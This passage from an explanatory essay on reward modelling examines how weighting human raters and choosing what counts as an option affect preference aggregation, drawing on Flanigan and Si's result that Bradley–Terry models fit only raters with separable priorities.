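| | Medical prompt | Coding prompt | Average |
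|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Programmer | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Group | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

Both people prefer P, but the group prefers Q. Training would produce Q even if the model could answer each prompt independently, because Q has the higher reward on both prompts.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the doctor has more weight on medicine. If the reason is that the doctor is better at identifying the right medical answer, the programmer's strong preference for P's medical response is weak evidence, and so is the doctor's for its code. Their agreement is then spurious, like Laura's and Ray's in the previous section. But if they are voters who will both use the model, each is willing to accept a worse answer on their own subject in exchange for a better one on the other's, and the group's rule prevents that trade.

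Raters with one weight for all prompts can still have unequal influence on a particular prompt. Suppose the doctor and the programmer both have a weight of 1. The doctor values the difference between the best and worst responses at 3 on medicine and 1 on code, and the programmer has the opposite values. If the developer rescales each prompt separately so that everyone's best response is worth 1 and their worst 0, the doctor's weight becomes three times the programmer's on medicine and a third of it on code. These weights are consistent across policies because they reflect how much each person cares.

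Ordinary comparisons can't establish this because each is made within a single prompt. Tripling all the doctor's rewards for medical responses would leave the doctor's ranking of every lottery over those responses unchanged. The developer would have to ask whether the doctor would accept a worse coding answer in return for a better medical one.

### What counts as an option

Dai and Fleisig treat prompt–response pairs as the options to be ranked. This is more demanding than ranking policies because it can require comparing responses to different prompts, whereas two policies always face the same prompts.

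| Options | What raters must be able to compare | Weights under strict consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt | Two answers to the same question | Can differ between prompts |
| Whole policies | Two versions of the model | One per rater |
| Prompt–response pairs | Answers to different questions | One per rater |

A developer could also choose something in between, such as policies for medical prompts only. Doctors would then have one weight throughout medicine and another elsewhere. The boundary would be hard to draw. A request to debug an insulin pump's software involves both medicine and programming, and a small change in wording could transfer control between doctors and programmers. Weights that shift gradually with the subject would avoid this abrupt change, but they would still allow reversals like the one between P and Q.

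Requiring consistency across policies makes sense only if people's judgements of single responses add up to their judgement of the whole system. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify when this condition holds. They describe a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks entire decision rules, meaning systems that assign an output to every input. A priority is perfectly separable if changing the output for one input is worth the same amount whatever the system does for other inputs. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model and similar models describe exactly those people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who are never undecided. For such a person, the best system is the one with the highest total score over all inputs.

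Preferences about fairness are often not separable. In an example from Flanigan and Si, a system must give each of two goods to one of two people, here called Ann and Ben. An egalitarian values the system at 1 if each person gets something and at 0 if one person gets both goods. When asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian gains 1 by choosing Ann over Ben if Ben will get the second good, and loses 1 if Ann will. The question doesn't specify who will get the second good, and the two possibilities cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal how much this person cares about equality.

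Now suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring family a weight of 0.1, and Ann is a relative. The family priority is worth 1 if Ann gets both goods, 0.5 if she gets one and 0 if she gets neither. Only this priority affects the answers, so a model fitted to them gives Ann both goods. That outcome is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 to the person, while an even split is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

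A rater may want a chatbot to recommend a variety of novels, or to avoid leaning towards one political party over many conversations. Such a rater may accept any single recommendation but object if the chatbot makes it every time. The theorem can still apply to these raters if they rank lotteries over whole policies by expected value, because it doesn't require a policy's value to be a sum over prompts. The group's value for a policy is then a weighted average of the raters' values. But a reward model that scores one response at a time can't represent that average, so a developer would have to evaluate complete systems.

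Inseparable priorities may also explain some of the instability described above. A rater who imagines different behaviour in other cases each time they are asked could give different answers to the same question, and Flanigan and Si note that such priorities can produce cycles. They suggest asking people to state their priorities first and then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons, but leave the method for future work. They also recommend letting people say they are undecided. In 20 interviews about allocating kidneys, 18 participants showed signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was difficult.

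### Treating one rater as several

A developer could still apply the theorem by treating each rater in each context as a separate rater. Ann would then count as two raters, one who sees the short reply first and one who sees it second, each with her own weight. The theorem then holds formally, as long as each of these raters has a fixed reward function.

The theorem then implies much less about people. It no longer requires Ann to have the same weight relative to Ben on medicine as on code, because Ann now counts as a different member in each context. It is also unclear what it would mean for Ann and Ben to count equally. If every member has a weight of 1 and Ann has worked in ten contexts while Ben has worked in one, Ann has ten times Ben's total weight. The developer could divide one unit of weight among Ann's contexts, but each share would then shrink whenever she worked in a new one,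 which fixed weights do not allow.

If context is defined broadly enough, any rule meets the consistency requirement. Suppose a rater's context includes who else is in the group. Ann in a group with Ben is then a different member from Ann in a group with Ben and Carol. Merging two groups replaces all their members with new ones, so the merged group is never the union of the original two, and the requirement never applies. Even a rule that gives Ann the same weight as Ben until Carol joins and three times his weight afterwards would pass. To keep the requirement meaningful, the developer has to fix the list of contexts before seeing who is in the group, and include only differences that ought to change a rater's influence. That would exclude the order of the replies but might include the subject of the prompt.
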